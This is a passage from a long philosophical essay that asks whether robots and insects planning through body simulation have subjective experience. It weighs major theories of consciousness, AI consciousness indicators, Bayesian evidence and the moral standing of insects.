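If Kanai and colleagues' proposal is correct and generating information is sufficient for consciousness, some planning robots may be conscious. ReaCog represents steps it isn't taking, but its designers supplied its body model. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's four-legged robot is a better candidate, because it learned its model by moving. *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, a reply to Kanai and colleagues, notes that many would find it too liberal to treat every representation of an actual or possible state of affairs as sufficient for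 consciousness, though it adds that their claim is somewhat more specific. Even the more specific claim seems to include image generators, which produce pictures of scenes that never existed.

### A self-model that is not recognised as a model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger discusses the four-legged robot in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008). He explains that the robot learned its shape by keeping 15 candidate models of its body and trying the movements for which the models' predictions differed most.

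Metzinger is one of the few consciousness theorists to give an explicit verdict on a robot that plans with a model of its body. He regards the body model as a real self-model that makes the robot more intelligent and is a first step towards autonomy. But he concludes that a self-model can be entirely unconscious, and that awareness is a further step.

To explain what else is needed, Metzinger distinguishes the self-model in general from its conscious part, which belongs to a single, highly integrated model of the world. One example is Philip, who had lost his left arm but felt that it was still there and paralysed. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran placed a mirror so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where his left hand would have been. When Philip tried to move both hands together, he felt the missing arm move. When he closed his eyes, it felt frozen again. His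 arm was still missing, so the movement he felt must have been in his brain's conscious model of it.

Metzinger also argues that a model of a body feels like being someone because the system cannot recognise the model as a model. When people look at a book, they seem to be in direct contact with it and don't notice the brain processes that represent it. Metzinger calls such representations "transparent" because people look straight through them. On his account, an organism has the experience of being a self when its brain's model of the whole organism is transparent in this way.

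Nothing in reaCog represents its body model as a model, but this is not enough to meet the condition, because Metzinger applies transparency only to conscious states. An unconscious model is neither transparent nor opaque. Failing to recognise its model as a model therefore gives a conscious system a sense of self, but does not make an unconscious system conscious.

The theory is also mainly about the experience of being someone, rather than experience in general. Metzinger accepts reports of conscious states without any sense of self, such as some mystical experiences, so a self-model isn't strictly necessary for experience. Nor does planning make the self-model transparent. Someone who imagines jumping a stream usually knows they are only imagining it. Metzinger speculates that early humans stood out because they could use more of the system that controls behaviour for offline simulation,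 while recognising their self-model as a model. On that view, sophisticated planning goes with a self-model that isn't transparent.

### Broadcasting, higher-order states and attention

Several of the best-known theories of consciousness concern what the brain does with information, whatever the information is about. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and is available to all of them. Baars compares the workspace to a theatre stage, where a spotlight of attention lights a few actors for a large audience.

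A simulated movement can be one of these actors. Someone who imagines falling off a ladder can describe the fall, remember it, feel afraid and decide to ask for help. The workspace can also contain a smell or a calculation, so the theory does not make body simulation necessary for experience. Simulation is not sufficient either, because its results may never reach the workspace. ReaCog uses a predicted fall only to determine whether to keep searching for a leg movement. A robot that could use the same prediction to change its route, warn others and revise its map would be a much better candidate for experience under this theory.

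According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. A person consciously sees a stream when they see it and also represent themselves as seeing it. A good model of the legs doesn't help meet this requirement, just as it doesn't help with reflexive consciousness. Body simulation may be relevant to a version developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, in which the brain has to judge whether activity in its sensory areas reflects the world, imagination or noise. Any planner has a practical version of this problem, since it must not mistake a simulated step for a real one. ReaCog's designers built in a switch that prevents this mistake, so ReaCog never has to make the judgement.

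Whether a machine that did all this would have experience is a separate question. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) points out that in 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Lau and Sid Kouider described the computations associated with consciousness without taking a position on whether those computations are sufficient for it.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano uses the body model as an analogy. In *Consciousness Engineered* (2016), he imagines building, in stages, a robot that is looking at an apple. The first version has a model of the apple and, once a language system is added, can report that the apple is red and round. The next version also has a model of itself, including its body's shape and how it moves, so it can say how tall it is and where it is standing. But it has no information for answering questions about its mental relationship to the apple.

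Graziano thinks the robot lacks a model of its own attention, the process by which a brain handles some signals more deeply than others. He calls this model an attention schema. It is simplified and leaves out the neurons. A robot with an attention schema would report that its mind somehow takes hold of the apple, and that this has no physical properties it can describe. Graziano thinks human claims about subjective awareness also come from an attention schema.

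A brain would need an attention schema to help control attention, just as it uses a body model to help control the body. If an anaesthetic makes a person's model of where their arm is wrong, they can still move the arm, but less steadily. Attention should likewise be less steady when its model fails. Graziano and his colleagues tested this by drawing people's attention with a visual cue that they noticed only some of the time. Attention to the cue fluctuated more when people were unaware of it, as the theory predicts. However, the experimenters made people unaware of the cue by changing how they masked it, and that change may have affected attention directly.

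On Graziano's theory, a body model is neither necessary nor sufficient for awareness. Awareness depends on an attention schema, which he does not think requires language. The tested reaCog has no model of its own attention, so it lacks what the theory requires. An engineer could add one, and Graziano has called his theory a foundation for building artificial consciousness. But the theory aims to explain why people say they are conscious and are so sure of it. If there is a further fact about whether the robot feels something, explaining the robot's reports about itself would not establish it.

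### What the system is made of

Under the theories above, a robot with the right organisation could in principle be conscious. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a different conclusion. It holds that experience depends on how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. Baldassarre and Granato describe a system with high Φ as one whose states are both highly distinct and highly integrated.

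In integrated information theory, planning is irrelevant to Φ, the measure of integrated information. Two machines could simulate the same steps and choose the same movement, yet have very different Φ because their parts are connected differently. ReaCog's body model is a network with many feedback connections, but it runs on a conventional computer, and Φ depends on the computer's circuits, not on the network they simulate. Supporters of the theory hold that conventional computers have almost no integrated information, whatever program they run. If someone built reaCog's network out of physical artificial neurons, it might have some experience, which would presumably continue when the planning layers were idle.

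The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that running the right program is enough for consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* uses his work to illustrate biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious. Seth emphasises the brain's predictions about the inside of the body, which help keep temperature, blood chemistry and heartbeat within the narrow limits an animal needs to survive. He argues that emotions and the basic feeling of being a living body arise from this regulation.

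Seth gives the body a central role, but the important model in his theory represents the body's internal condition rather than how far its legs can reach. A completely paralysed person still has a heartbeat to regulate and may be fully conscious. ReaCog has nothing comparable to regulate, and even with a battery gauge and temperature sensors it would not be alive. An insect is alive and regulates its body, so biological naturalism allows that it might have experience, whether or not it plans.

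### Forward models of the brain's own processing

Like Barron and Klein, Brian Key, Oressia Zalucki and Deborah Brown argue that experience depends on a brain's internal models, but they reach the opposite conclusion about insects. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, they start from the premise that an animal experiences a stimulus only if its brain is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. By "aware" they mean that the brain has information about its internal state, which requires a circuit that monitors that state.

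They describe three levels of this awareness, using pain as their example. At the first level, neurons in the pain pathway detect and recognise a harmful stimulus, and the pathway produces a response. At the second level, a forward model outside the pathway receives a copy of the stimulus and predicts the response. A stored list of responses to particular stimuli would not count, because the model has to calculate a prediction for each new input. At the third level, a second forward model predicts the output of the first, also using information from the rest of the brain.

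In symbols, let S be the signal from the stimulus, R the pathway's response and G the information from elsewhere in the brain:

P₁ = f₁(S), with error R − P₁

P₂ = f₂(S, G), with error P₁ − P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the two predictions. Circuits called comparators calculate the errors, which the models use to improve their predictions. Suppose a pinprick produces a response of 10 in the pain pathway and the first model predicts 8. Its error is 2, so it adjusts its next prediction upwards. The second model, which also has the information that the animal is fleeing, predicts that the first model's output will be 7. Its error is 1, because the first model's output was 8.

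Key, Zalucki and Brown argue that one forward model is not enough for experience, because the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement, contains forward models but is not necessary for awareness. A single model that uses only local information also makes mistakes, because other parts of the brain affect the pathway too. The second model corrects for this and makes its prediction available to the whole brain. They consider this two-level arrangement necessary but not sufficient for experience. They describe all three levels as "preconscious" and don't specify what has to happen next.

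Key, Zalucki and Brown then look for the arrangement in fruit flies. A fruit fly larva bends and rolls away like a corkscrew when something sharp or hot touches it. The nerve cord can produce this escape without the brain, and they find no circuit there that monitors the process from outside.

The larva's brain is a harder case, because flies can learn to avoid a smell that has come with something harmful. In the circuits for this learning, dopamine neurons do act as comparators. They calculate the difference between the harmful input and the output of the mushroom body, which the mushroom body then uses to learn. But Key, Zalucki and Brown argue that these neurons combine information about smell and harm, so they can't represent pain alone, and that they are part of the processing instead of a separate monitor. In the adult brain, several regions exchange signals about harm, but none seems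 to receive a full copy of another's output, which a comparator would need.

They conclude that fruit flies, and insects with similar brains, cannot feel pain. They say this conclusion could be overturned, since their theory may be wrong and knowledge of the fly's nervous system may be incomplete. Researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, which should make the claim about the brain's connections easier to check.

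Key, Zalucki and Brown disagree with Barron and Klein mostly about what a brain has to model. Barron and Klein think it must model the moving body in its surroundings, which the insect central complex may do. Key, Zalucki and Brown think it must model its own processing, which an animal could fail to do even with a superb model of its body. The dragonfly that predicts how its steering will move the image of its prey would still not meet their condition, because a single forward model, like those in the cerebellum, could make that prediction.

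Key, Zalucki and Brown also offer evidence against the importance of the midbrain. Removing the superior colliculus has only modest effects on vision in rodents and monkeys, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. Barron and Klein can reply, as they do about blindsight, that the cortex supplies the contents of vision. But the superior colliculus is supposed to locate the animal in its world, so it is surprising that removing it affects vision so little.

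The weakest part of the argument is the claim that two forward models are necessary. Key, Zalucki and Brown add the second mainly because it improves prediction and spreads the result through the brain. These are good reasons to expect a second model in a well-designed controller, but they do not explain why an animal with only one would feel nothing. They also cite evidence that damage to the relevant circuits disturbs pain in people. As with the cortex, this may show only what human brains depend on.

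The tested reaCog does not meet their standard because it has a model of its body but no second model that predicts the output of the first. An engineer could add one fairly easily, which is another reason to take seriously their statement that having both models is not sufficient.

### Using several theories at once

The table compares the theories. Metzinger considered an actual planning robot, but most of the other verdicts in the last column are inferences from what each theory requires.

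| Theory | What experience depends on | Role of body simulation | Does a planning robot like reaCog have experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesslow's simulation theory | Sensory activity, from outside or produced internally | Sufficient for an inner world in a functional sense | Unclear, since it depends on whether the robot's perception is experienced |
| Information generation | Representing absent things with a learned model | One way to meet the requirement | Possibly, if it learned its model |
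| Self-model theory | A unified model of the world; a sense of self also needs a transparent self-model | Helpful, but not sufficient | No, because its self-model can be unconscious |
| Global workspace theory | Making information available to many systems | Can supply contents, but neither necessary nor sufficient | No, unless many systems can use its predictions |
| Higher-order theories | Representing one's own mental states | Neither necessary nor sufficient | No |
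| Attention schema theory | A model of one's own attention | An analogy only | No, unless it also models its attention |
| Integrated information theory | The physical integration of the system | Irrelevant | Almost none on an ordinary computer |
| Biological naturalism | Being alive and, for Seth, regulating a living body | Not sufficient | No |
| Hierarchical forward models | Two levels of models of the brain's own processing, and something further | Not sufficient | No |

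Nobody knows which theory of consciousness is right, so one option is to look for features that several theories treat as important. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors did this for AI systems in a 2023 report. According to *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023), they derived a list of "indicator properties" from scientific work on consciousness and checked which ones particular systems had. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the report listed 14 indicators and concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that had the indicators.

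The indicator closest to body simulation is embodiment. A system has it if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses this model in perception or control. A walker with a camera would qualify if it used such a model to distinguish changes in the image caused by its own movement from changes in the world. The system doesn't need a physical body, so a character in a computer simulation could qualify.

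This definition is close to that of a forward model in online use, and it doesn't mention planning. ReaCog probably has the indicator, because its body model helps control its joints on a tight curve. It would have the indicator even without its planning layers. The hunting dragonfly probably has it too. A system that used a model only to compare moves in advance, like a chess program, would not clearly qualify.

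Butlin, Long and colleagues give embodiment limited weight. They treat it as one possible requirement among many and do not claim that it is sufficient for consciousness. They consider a system with more of the indicators a better candidate, but set no score at which it counts as conscious. Their later paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), says the indicators can inform how confident people should be that a particular system is conscious.

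ReaCog would do poorly on most of the list because it has no global workspace, no higher-order representations and no model of its attention. The list pairs embodiment with agency, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as learning from feedback and selecting outputs based on goals. ReaCog selects movements that keep it upright, but it can't store what it learns from a successful movement, so it has only partial agency.

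Butlin, Long and colleagues also based the 2023 list on a disputed working hypothesis, computational functionalism, which holds that the right computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If Seth is right, a machine could have all 14 indicators and still experience nothing. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* criticises the method on these grounds and questions whether people can judge that a specific AI system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports an argument in the 2025 version that the method can include theories that reject functionalism. Including them would require different kinds of indicators, such as whether the system is alive, and a better body model would not help a robot meet those.

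## How could a functional capacity be evidence of experience at all?

A list of indicators can raise confidence that an agent has experience only if functions can be evidence of experience. A function can be evidence without being proof, as long as agents with experience are more likely to have the function than agents without experience. Cruse and Schilling titled their 2016 commentary *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, and few of their opponents would disagree that proof is lacking.

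### From one's own mind to other minds

In their objection to Barron and Klein, Cruse and Schilling accepted that each of us can infer other people's experience from our own, because human brains are alike. Generalizing from one known case is usually unreliable, but it works here because other people's brains are like mine in nearly every respect. They almost certainly share whichever feature of my brain produces experience, so I don't need to know which feature that is.

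With a bee, unlike another person, I need to know which features of the brain produce experience. Suppose, as an invented example, that the human brain has ten features and that exactly one of them, each equally likely, produces experience. Other people have all ten. If a bee has four, the chance that it has the right one is 40 per cent, and if a robot has only one, its chance is 10 per cent. If experience requires two of the ten together, any pair being equally likely, the bee's chance falls to about 13 per cent and the robot's to zero. Nobody can really count features like this, but the example shows how the analogy with humans can weaken gradually in other species and machines instead of applying only to humans.

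Key (2016) accepts the search for neural mechanisms but cautions that it works better for related species with similar anatomy and brain development than for distant ones. Hill points to a different risk, that people attribute minds too readily. In a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move like living creatures, and viewers find it almost impossible not to see emotions in them. The impression that a jumping spider on its tower is thinking hard may be no better as evidence of a mind.

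Cruse and Schilling would therefore start by finding out which properties of neural networks go with experience in people. They don't expect this to solve the hard problem, but they suspect it might seem less hard once researchers could reliably predict when experience occurs. Heredia Cedillo, Lambert and Morsella (2024), in *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures*, similarly recommend first defining the kind of consciousness in question, then finding what separates conscious from unconscious processes in people, and then generalising.

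Veit, in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, objects that evidence from humans becomes less reliable the more distantly an animal is related to us. Researchers who start with people may mistake a peculiarity of human experience for something basic. Veit would still use human evidence, but alongside evidence about how early animals lived and what problems they faced. The worry is fair, because researchers could correctly identify which of the ten features matters in people, yet a bee might have some older way of producing experience that isn't among the ten.

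### Will science close the gap?

Klein and Barron are less troubled by the gap between function and experience. They call themselves "Type-C materialists", a term from Chalmers's 2003 classification. All materialists hold that experience is physical. Type-A materialists think that once the functions are explained, there is nothing left to explain. Type-B materialists think that experience is a brain process, but that people may never be able to see why it must be. Type-C materialists think that the gap looks unbridgeable now, but that scientific progress will eventually close it.

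Klein and Barron compare the study of consciousness today with the study of vital forces before modern physiology. The gap between living and non-living matter once seemed just as great, and scientists bridged it by developing better concepts. A philosopher at New York University expressed a similar hope on the website Edge, while admitting that nobody currently has any idea how to close the gap for consciousness.

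Chalmers had rejected the comparison with vital forces in 1995. The vitalists doubted that physical processes could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, so explaining those functions answered them. The doubt about experience remains even after the functions are explained. He also considers the type-C position unstable. Physical science describes structures and how they change, and if such descriptions don't explain experience now, it is hard to see why more of them would.

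Even if Klein and Barron are right that science will eventually connect experience with some function, they would still have to show that it will be the function they have picked. A type-C materialist could just as well choose a global workspace, or the regulation of temperature and blood chemistry. Type-C materialism makes it sensible to look for evidence of experience in what brains do, but it gives no reason to favor body models in particular.

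### Morgan's Canon

Klein and Barron suspect that many of their critics are relying on Morgan's Canon, a rule the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. It says not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process when a lower one would do. Under this rule, an explanation of the walker at the gap should stop at the table of predicted steps. Key argued similarly about fish, comparing people who believe that fish feel pain to believers in Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary object that orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody has to disprove the teapot, because the burden of proof lies with the believer.

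Klein and Barron reply that Morgan's Canon counts against experience only if experience is a "higher" process. They think experience is ancient and widespread, so a critic who invokes the Canon assumes the point in dispute. They also note that by 1903 Morgan had amended the Canon to allow a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it, and they regard their comparison of brains as such evidence.

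The first part of this reply is convincing. But a critic can be cautious about attributing experience simply because adding it to the explanation predicts nothing new, without ranking experience as high or low. Cruse and Schilling (2013), in *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?*, argue that one can discuss what reaCog does without mentioning experience. The second part of the reply relies on Merker's theory about which similarities between brains matter.

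*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, following the philosopher Kristin Andrews, recommends reversing the starting assumption and presuming that many animals are conscious. This raises the probability of experience before the evidence from planning is considered, but leaves open how much that evidence should change the probability.

### Natural zombies and imaginary ones

In *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* (2008), Allen-Hermanson asks which animals experience the world through their senses and which are "mere robots". Animals of the second kind would be natural zombies, with access consciousness in Block's sense but no subjective experience.

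Allen-Hermanson thinks that bees may be natural zombies, creatures that behave as they do without experience, because their senses seem to work like blindsight. In *Is cortex unnecessary?* (2016), he says he had worried that this comparison was superficial, since the brains of bees and primates look so different. But Klein and Barron may have given him a better basis for it. If a bee's brain does the work of a midbrain, and the midbrain guides people with blindsight, a bee might be in that condition all the time. The same anatomical similarity can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one thinks the midbrain supplies experience or can work without it.

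Chalmers imagined a zombie twin who, unlike a natural zombie, was physically identical to him but had no experience. Conscious Entities' *Insect thoughts*, a blog post about Barron and Klein's paper, argues that if such a twin is possible, no anatomical evidence could show whether any creature has experience, since even a complete human brain would not be proof. It makes the same point with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the science of colour vision but not what colours look like. The post concludes that Barron and Klein were probably describing access consciousness.

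If this argument were sound, anatomical evidence would be worthless for people too. A neurologist could not treat an active brain as a sign that a patient was conscious, and I would have no reason to think my neighbour has experience. The argument fails because it treats a lack of proof as a lack of evidence. Dark clouds are evidence of rain because they usually bring it, even though we can imagine a world where they never do. Chalmers himself thinks the actual laws of nature rule out zombies, and he expects any system organised exactly like a brain to have the same experience.

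*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* makes a similar mistake about robots. It argues that anyone who accepts the hard problem must conclude that no robot will ever be genuinely conscious. But someone can believe function does not logically guarantee experience and still think some robots would have experiences. Klein and Barron say they are "unimpressed by conceivability arguments", but accepting those arguments would barely change how they weigh the evidence.

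### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule gives the probability of experience after a finding. As before, E is the hypothesis that an agent is capable of experience, and S is the finding that it plans by simulating its body:

P(E | S) = P(S | E) × P(E) / [P(S | E) × P(E) + P(S | not E) × P(not E)]

P(S | E) is the probability of finding simulation in an agent that has experience, and P(S | not E) is the probability of finding it in an agent that has none. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of agent and the prior probability of experience is 0.10, so that 100 kinds have it and 900 do not. Suppose also that 90 per cent of those with experience plan by simulation. The result then depends on how many of the others do:

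| Share of agents without experience that simulate | Simulate, with experience | Simulate, without experience | P(E given S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 90 | 540 | 0.14 |
| 9% | 90 | 81 | 0.53 |

These numbers are invented. In the first row, simulation is equally common among agents with and without experience, so finding it isn't evidence either way. In the second row, it is weak evidence of experience. In the third, it is ten times as common among agents with experience as among those without, and an agent that simulates is more likely than not to have experience.

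These results depend only on the ratio between the two rates. Planning may well be rare even among animals that feel pain. If 9 per cent of agents with experience planned and 0.9 per cent of the others did, finding planning in an animal would still raise the probability of experience from 0.10 to 0.53. Finding that an animal doesn't plan would lower the probability from 0.10 to about 0.01 with the rates in the third row of the table, but only to about 0.09 with these lower rates. Failing to find planning could therefore be very weak evidence against experience, even if finding it is good evidence for experience.

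The parties disagree most about the rate in the first column. Anyone who thinks natural zombies are common, and that most planners are like a reaCog that feels nothing, will choose a rate near the top of the table. Barron and Klein would put the rate at zero for their unified model, but not for planning.

American Scientist's *Expanding Consciousness* gives a reason to expect the capacity to be rare in agents without experience. It describes consciousness as an adaptation that helps moving animals make sense of sensory information, and suggests that consciousness can do this more efficiently than any unconscious mechanism. If so, natural selection would seldom have produced skilful moving animals without experience. But the writers offer the efficiency claim as a belief, and it fits badly with how little Cruse and Schilling had to add to reaCog's body model to make reaCog plan. Either such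 simple machinery is enough for experience, or an agent without experience could easily have it.

A researcher can't measure how common planning is among agents that lack experience just by counting, because choosing which agents to count requires knowing what experience depends on. For example, a researcher who includes reaCog assumes that it feels nothing, but one who takes seriously the possibility that it feels something might leave it out.

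This problem also arises in studies of people. Birch calls one version of it the "dilemma of demandingness" in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. There is good evidence that a healthy human brain with a full global workspace is sufficient for experience, because people with such brains can report what they experience, but no other animal has the full human version. A less demanding condition, such as Merker's, could apply to a bee, but researchers have to test it on patients who can't report anything.

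Several weak findings can together be stronger evidence than any one of them. Chittka and colleagues would like to see evidence of several abilities, ideally all in one species. If the probability of experience starts at 0.10, three independent findings, each 1.5 times as likely in agents with experience as in agents without it, would raise it to about 0.27. However, planning, attention and flexible learning may all come from having a capable nervous system. The findings would then not be independent, and the second and third would add much less than the first.

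### Like effects, like causes

Tye (2016), in *Are insects sentient?*, suggests a way to judge whether animals have experiences without first settling on a theory of experience. Pain causes a complex pattern of behavior in people. If another animal shows a similar pattern, we have reason to think that it is in pain too, because similar effects tend to have similar causes. Further discoveries can defeat this reason. For example, if an autopsy revealed that someone had no brain and that other people had been controlling the body from outside, we would conclude that this apparent person had never felt anything.

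ReaCog is a good test of Tye's rule. People often choose a difficult step after imagining it, and reaCog chooses one after running it on a body model. Knowing exactly how reaCog works does not by itself defeat the inference, though many would say it does. A complete account of someone's neurons would presumably explain their choice too, without showing that they had imagined nothing. A difference between the two mechanisms would defeat the inference if it mattered to experience, but Tye's rule does not specify which differences matter.

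Birch raises the same difficulty with much simpler systems. People learn to avoid things that have hurt them, and the unpleasant experience is often part of the cause. Researchers have also found learned avoidance in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain and in nematodes, which have 302 neurons. Anyone reluctant to attribute pain to a spinal cord needs a principled reason. Tye's method is meant to work without a theory, but when he argues that lacking a cortex does not defeat the inference, he relies on the children with hydranencephaly, whom Merker uses as evidence for his theory.

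Tye also recommends testing whether animals have some grasp of how things appear to them, as distinct from how things are. Passing such a test would be evidence of experience, but failing it would be little evidence against it, since a one-year-old can be in pain without being able to think about pain.

Even success can be hard to interpret. In a 2013 experiment by Perry and Barron, honey bees chose between two visual options, one leading to a reward and the other to bitter quinine. Bees that could also leave without choosing did better overall, especially when the options were hard to tell apart, as if they knew when they were unsure. But Klein and Barron point out that a bee might leave by default whenever both options are equally attractive, which would require no representation of its own uncertainty.

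### Abilities that conscious perception helps

Birch's own method begins with a modest assumption, the facilitation hypothesis. It holds that, all else being equal, consciously perceiving something helps certain abilities more than unconsciously perceiving it does. The hypothesis does not specify why, and he argues that it is compatible with all currently popular theories of consciousness.

The first step is to find those abilities in people. One candidate is learning that a tone predicts a puff of air that comes after a gap. Another comes from a 2018 study by Travers, Frith and Shea, in which arrowheads appeared on a screen before a target appeared on the left or right. The arrowheads influenced people's responses even when a second image masked the arrowheads. But only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned how their direction related to the target's position, and adjusted when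 the researchers reversed that relation. A third candidate is learning to link one sense with another, though the evidence for it is more mixed.

The next step is to look for the same cluster of abilities in animals. Bees adapt quickly when the colour that signals nectar changes. Bumblebees trained on a scent laid out in the shape of a cross later preferred crosses that they could see. Honey bees can connect a smell with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but they have not been shown to learn how long the delay is. In people, learning the length of the delay seems to require awareness.

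Birch then proposes to mask what the animal perceives. If masking disabled the whole cluster in bees but left simpler kinds of learning intact, as it seems to do in people, this would be much better evidence than any one ability. He compares the cluster to the symptoms of a disease, which make the disease more likely without guaranteeing it. Klein and Barron doubt that behavioural criteria alone will ever identify the animals with experience. Birch explicitly disagrees, but nobody had done the masking tests on bees when he wrote, and he declined to take either side.

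Planning by body simulation is not among his three candidates. To test whether it should be added, researchers could briefly show people a gap, mask it on half of the trials, and ask them to choose between two ways of stepping across. If people chose well only when they had consciously seen the gap, planning would belong on the list. Human studies of correcting a reach or imagining a movement have not tested this directly.

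The method also has a weakness that more experiments may not remove, because a mask interrupts the processing of a stimulus as well as the experience of it. Suppose a robot passed camera signals to its memory and planner only when they were strong enough. A mask that weakened the signals enough would switch off all its more demanding abilities at once and leave its reflexes working. The same result in a bee would be good evidence that many of its abilities share a gateway. A global workspace theorist would find this very significant, but someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue would not.

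### Why an engineered system has the function

ReaCog plans because Cruse and Schilling designed it to, and they would have done so whether or not the result had any experience. The probability that a robot like this plans is therefore close to 1 with or without experience, so finding that it plans is no evidence either way. Similarly, smoke in a kitchen is good evidence of fire, but smoke at a concert may just come from the band's smoke machine.

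This reasoning treats planning as a symptom of experience. If planning instead produced experience, it would do so whatever the builders' motives, just as water boils whether someone heats it on purpose or by accident. So someone who dismisses a robot's planning as evidence of experience only because engineers put it there is assuming that planning doesn't produce experience.

*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* extends the worry to large language models. These models can produce reports like a conscious person's, but they lack biological detail and an evolutionary history shared with other species, so a test based on verbal reports could overestimate their consciousness.

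Natural selection also favours planning because an animal that avoids falls leaves more offspring, whether or not it feels anything when it simulates one. Its planning is better evidence of experience than a robot's only if planning and experience tended to evolve together. If a monkey simulates a jump with brain structures inherited from an ancestor it shares with people, and people experience imagining a jump, the monkey may well experience it too. The last common ancestor of spiders and people is too distant to support the same argument, and if *Portia* spiders plan their detours, that ability probably evolved separately.

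### If there is no further fact

Every calculation above assumes that an agent either has experience or lacks it, and that this could remain unknown even after scientists had explained everything the agent does. Illusionists, of whom the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish are the best known, reject that assumption. Their view is a form of type-A materialism. They agree that people see colours and suffer pain, but deny that these states have private, indescribable qualities that no account of the brain's workings could capture. They think the brain represents its own states in a way that makes them seem to have such qualities. Scientists then have to explain why people are so convinced that there is a hard problem, and Graziano's attention schema is one attempt at an explanation.

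An illusionist could agree with Cruse and Schilling about how reaCog works and still reject their agnosticism. On this view, once we know what reaCog senses, predicts and represents about itself, there is no hidden fact left to be agnostic about. The two groups in the table would disappear, because only structure and function could distinguish one perfect functional copy from another. People would still have to decide how similar to them an agent must be before they call it conscious, and they might set different thresholds for different purposes.

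Illusionism gives little support for treating planning as evidence of experience. If being conscious means being subject to the illusion of phenomenal experience, a conscious agent has to represent its own mental states, and a model of its legs does not represent those. An illusionist with a broader notion of consciousness could count planning as one of many components of consciousness, though probably a minor one.

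The usual objection is that pain cannot be an illusion, because if something seems to hurt, it hurts. Illusionists answer that "seeming" is only how the brain represents its state and what the person is then inclined to judge. Many people find this impossible to believe about their own pain, and it is unclear what experiment could change their minds. Frankish has also criticised Veit, a fellow naturalist, for keeping Cartesian assumptions in his evolutionary account, roughly that experience is private and separate from the workings of the brain. Veit denies that his account depends on these assumptions.

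### Experience without suffering

The 0.53 in the table is the probability of hypothesis E, that an agent can have any experience at all, not the probability that it can suffer. If half of all such agents with experience could suffer, the probability that an agent can suffer would be about a quarter. Body simulation has little bearing on whether an agent with experience can suffer, because an agent can predict that a step will end in a fall, and reject the step, without finding anything unpleasant.

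*Subjective experience and moral standing* (Lamey, 2016) asks how people should treat a creature that is conscious but can feel neither pleasure nor pain. Animal ethicists have usually treated consciousness and the capacity to suffer as going together. Lamey thinks suffering matters in its own right, so a merely conscious creature should count for less than one that can suffer. But he doubts that it counts for nothing. He imagines an animal that could feel pleasure and pain but never does. Killing it painlessly on a whim would still seem to need a justification.

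The example is an imperfect test because this animal, unlike a merely conscious one, might have enjoyed something later. Still, Lamey's conclusion is moderate. He would save a dog before a merely conscious insect, and the insect before a plant. He would let a mosquito out of the house when this is easy, but he thinks it is permissible to kill one that lands on your arm.

Whether insects can suffer is a separate dispute. Klein and Barron find it obvious that insects, if conscious, feel pain in a basic sense, as a sensation that helps protect the body, much as hunger helps keep it fed. Tye doubts that most insects feel pain, because tsetse flies go on feeding when half-dissected and locusts have kept eating while mantises ate them. But he thinks honey bees can feel anxious, because agitated bees respond to ambiguous stimuli as anxious people do.

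This matters a great deal because people kill enormous numbers of insects, mostly unintentionally. Bob Fischer (2016), a philosopher who works on animal ethics, argued that if Klein and Barron are right, insects may well be able to feel pain, and the standard approach to animal ethics would then have implausible results. He took this as a reason to develop alternatives to that approach. At the time, he argued against insect pain more often than for it, but in *The Case for Insect Consciousness* (2025) he describes the evidence for it as mounting, however one approaches the issue.

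As one alternative, Klein and Barron suggest that people may have duties to insects in aggregate. People might owe it to honey bees not to drive them extinct with pesticides, even if any single bee matters very little.

Planning might also matter morally even without experience. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers argues that navigating insects and spiders have beliefs, desires and plans broadly like ours, and that this makes them possible objects of sympathy and moral concern. The tested version of reaCog would be a doubtful case, because it has no competing desires and does not want anything in the ordinary sense.

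Birch recommends proportionate precautions wherever there is even tentative evidence of abilities linked to consciousness. He adds that nobody yet has a good understanding of which precautions would be proportionate for bees.
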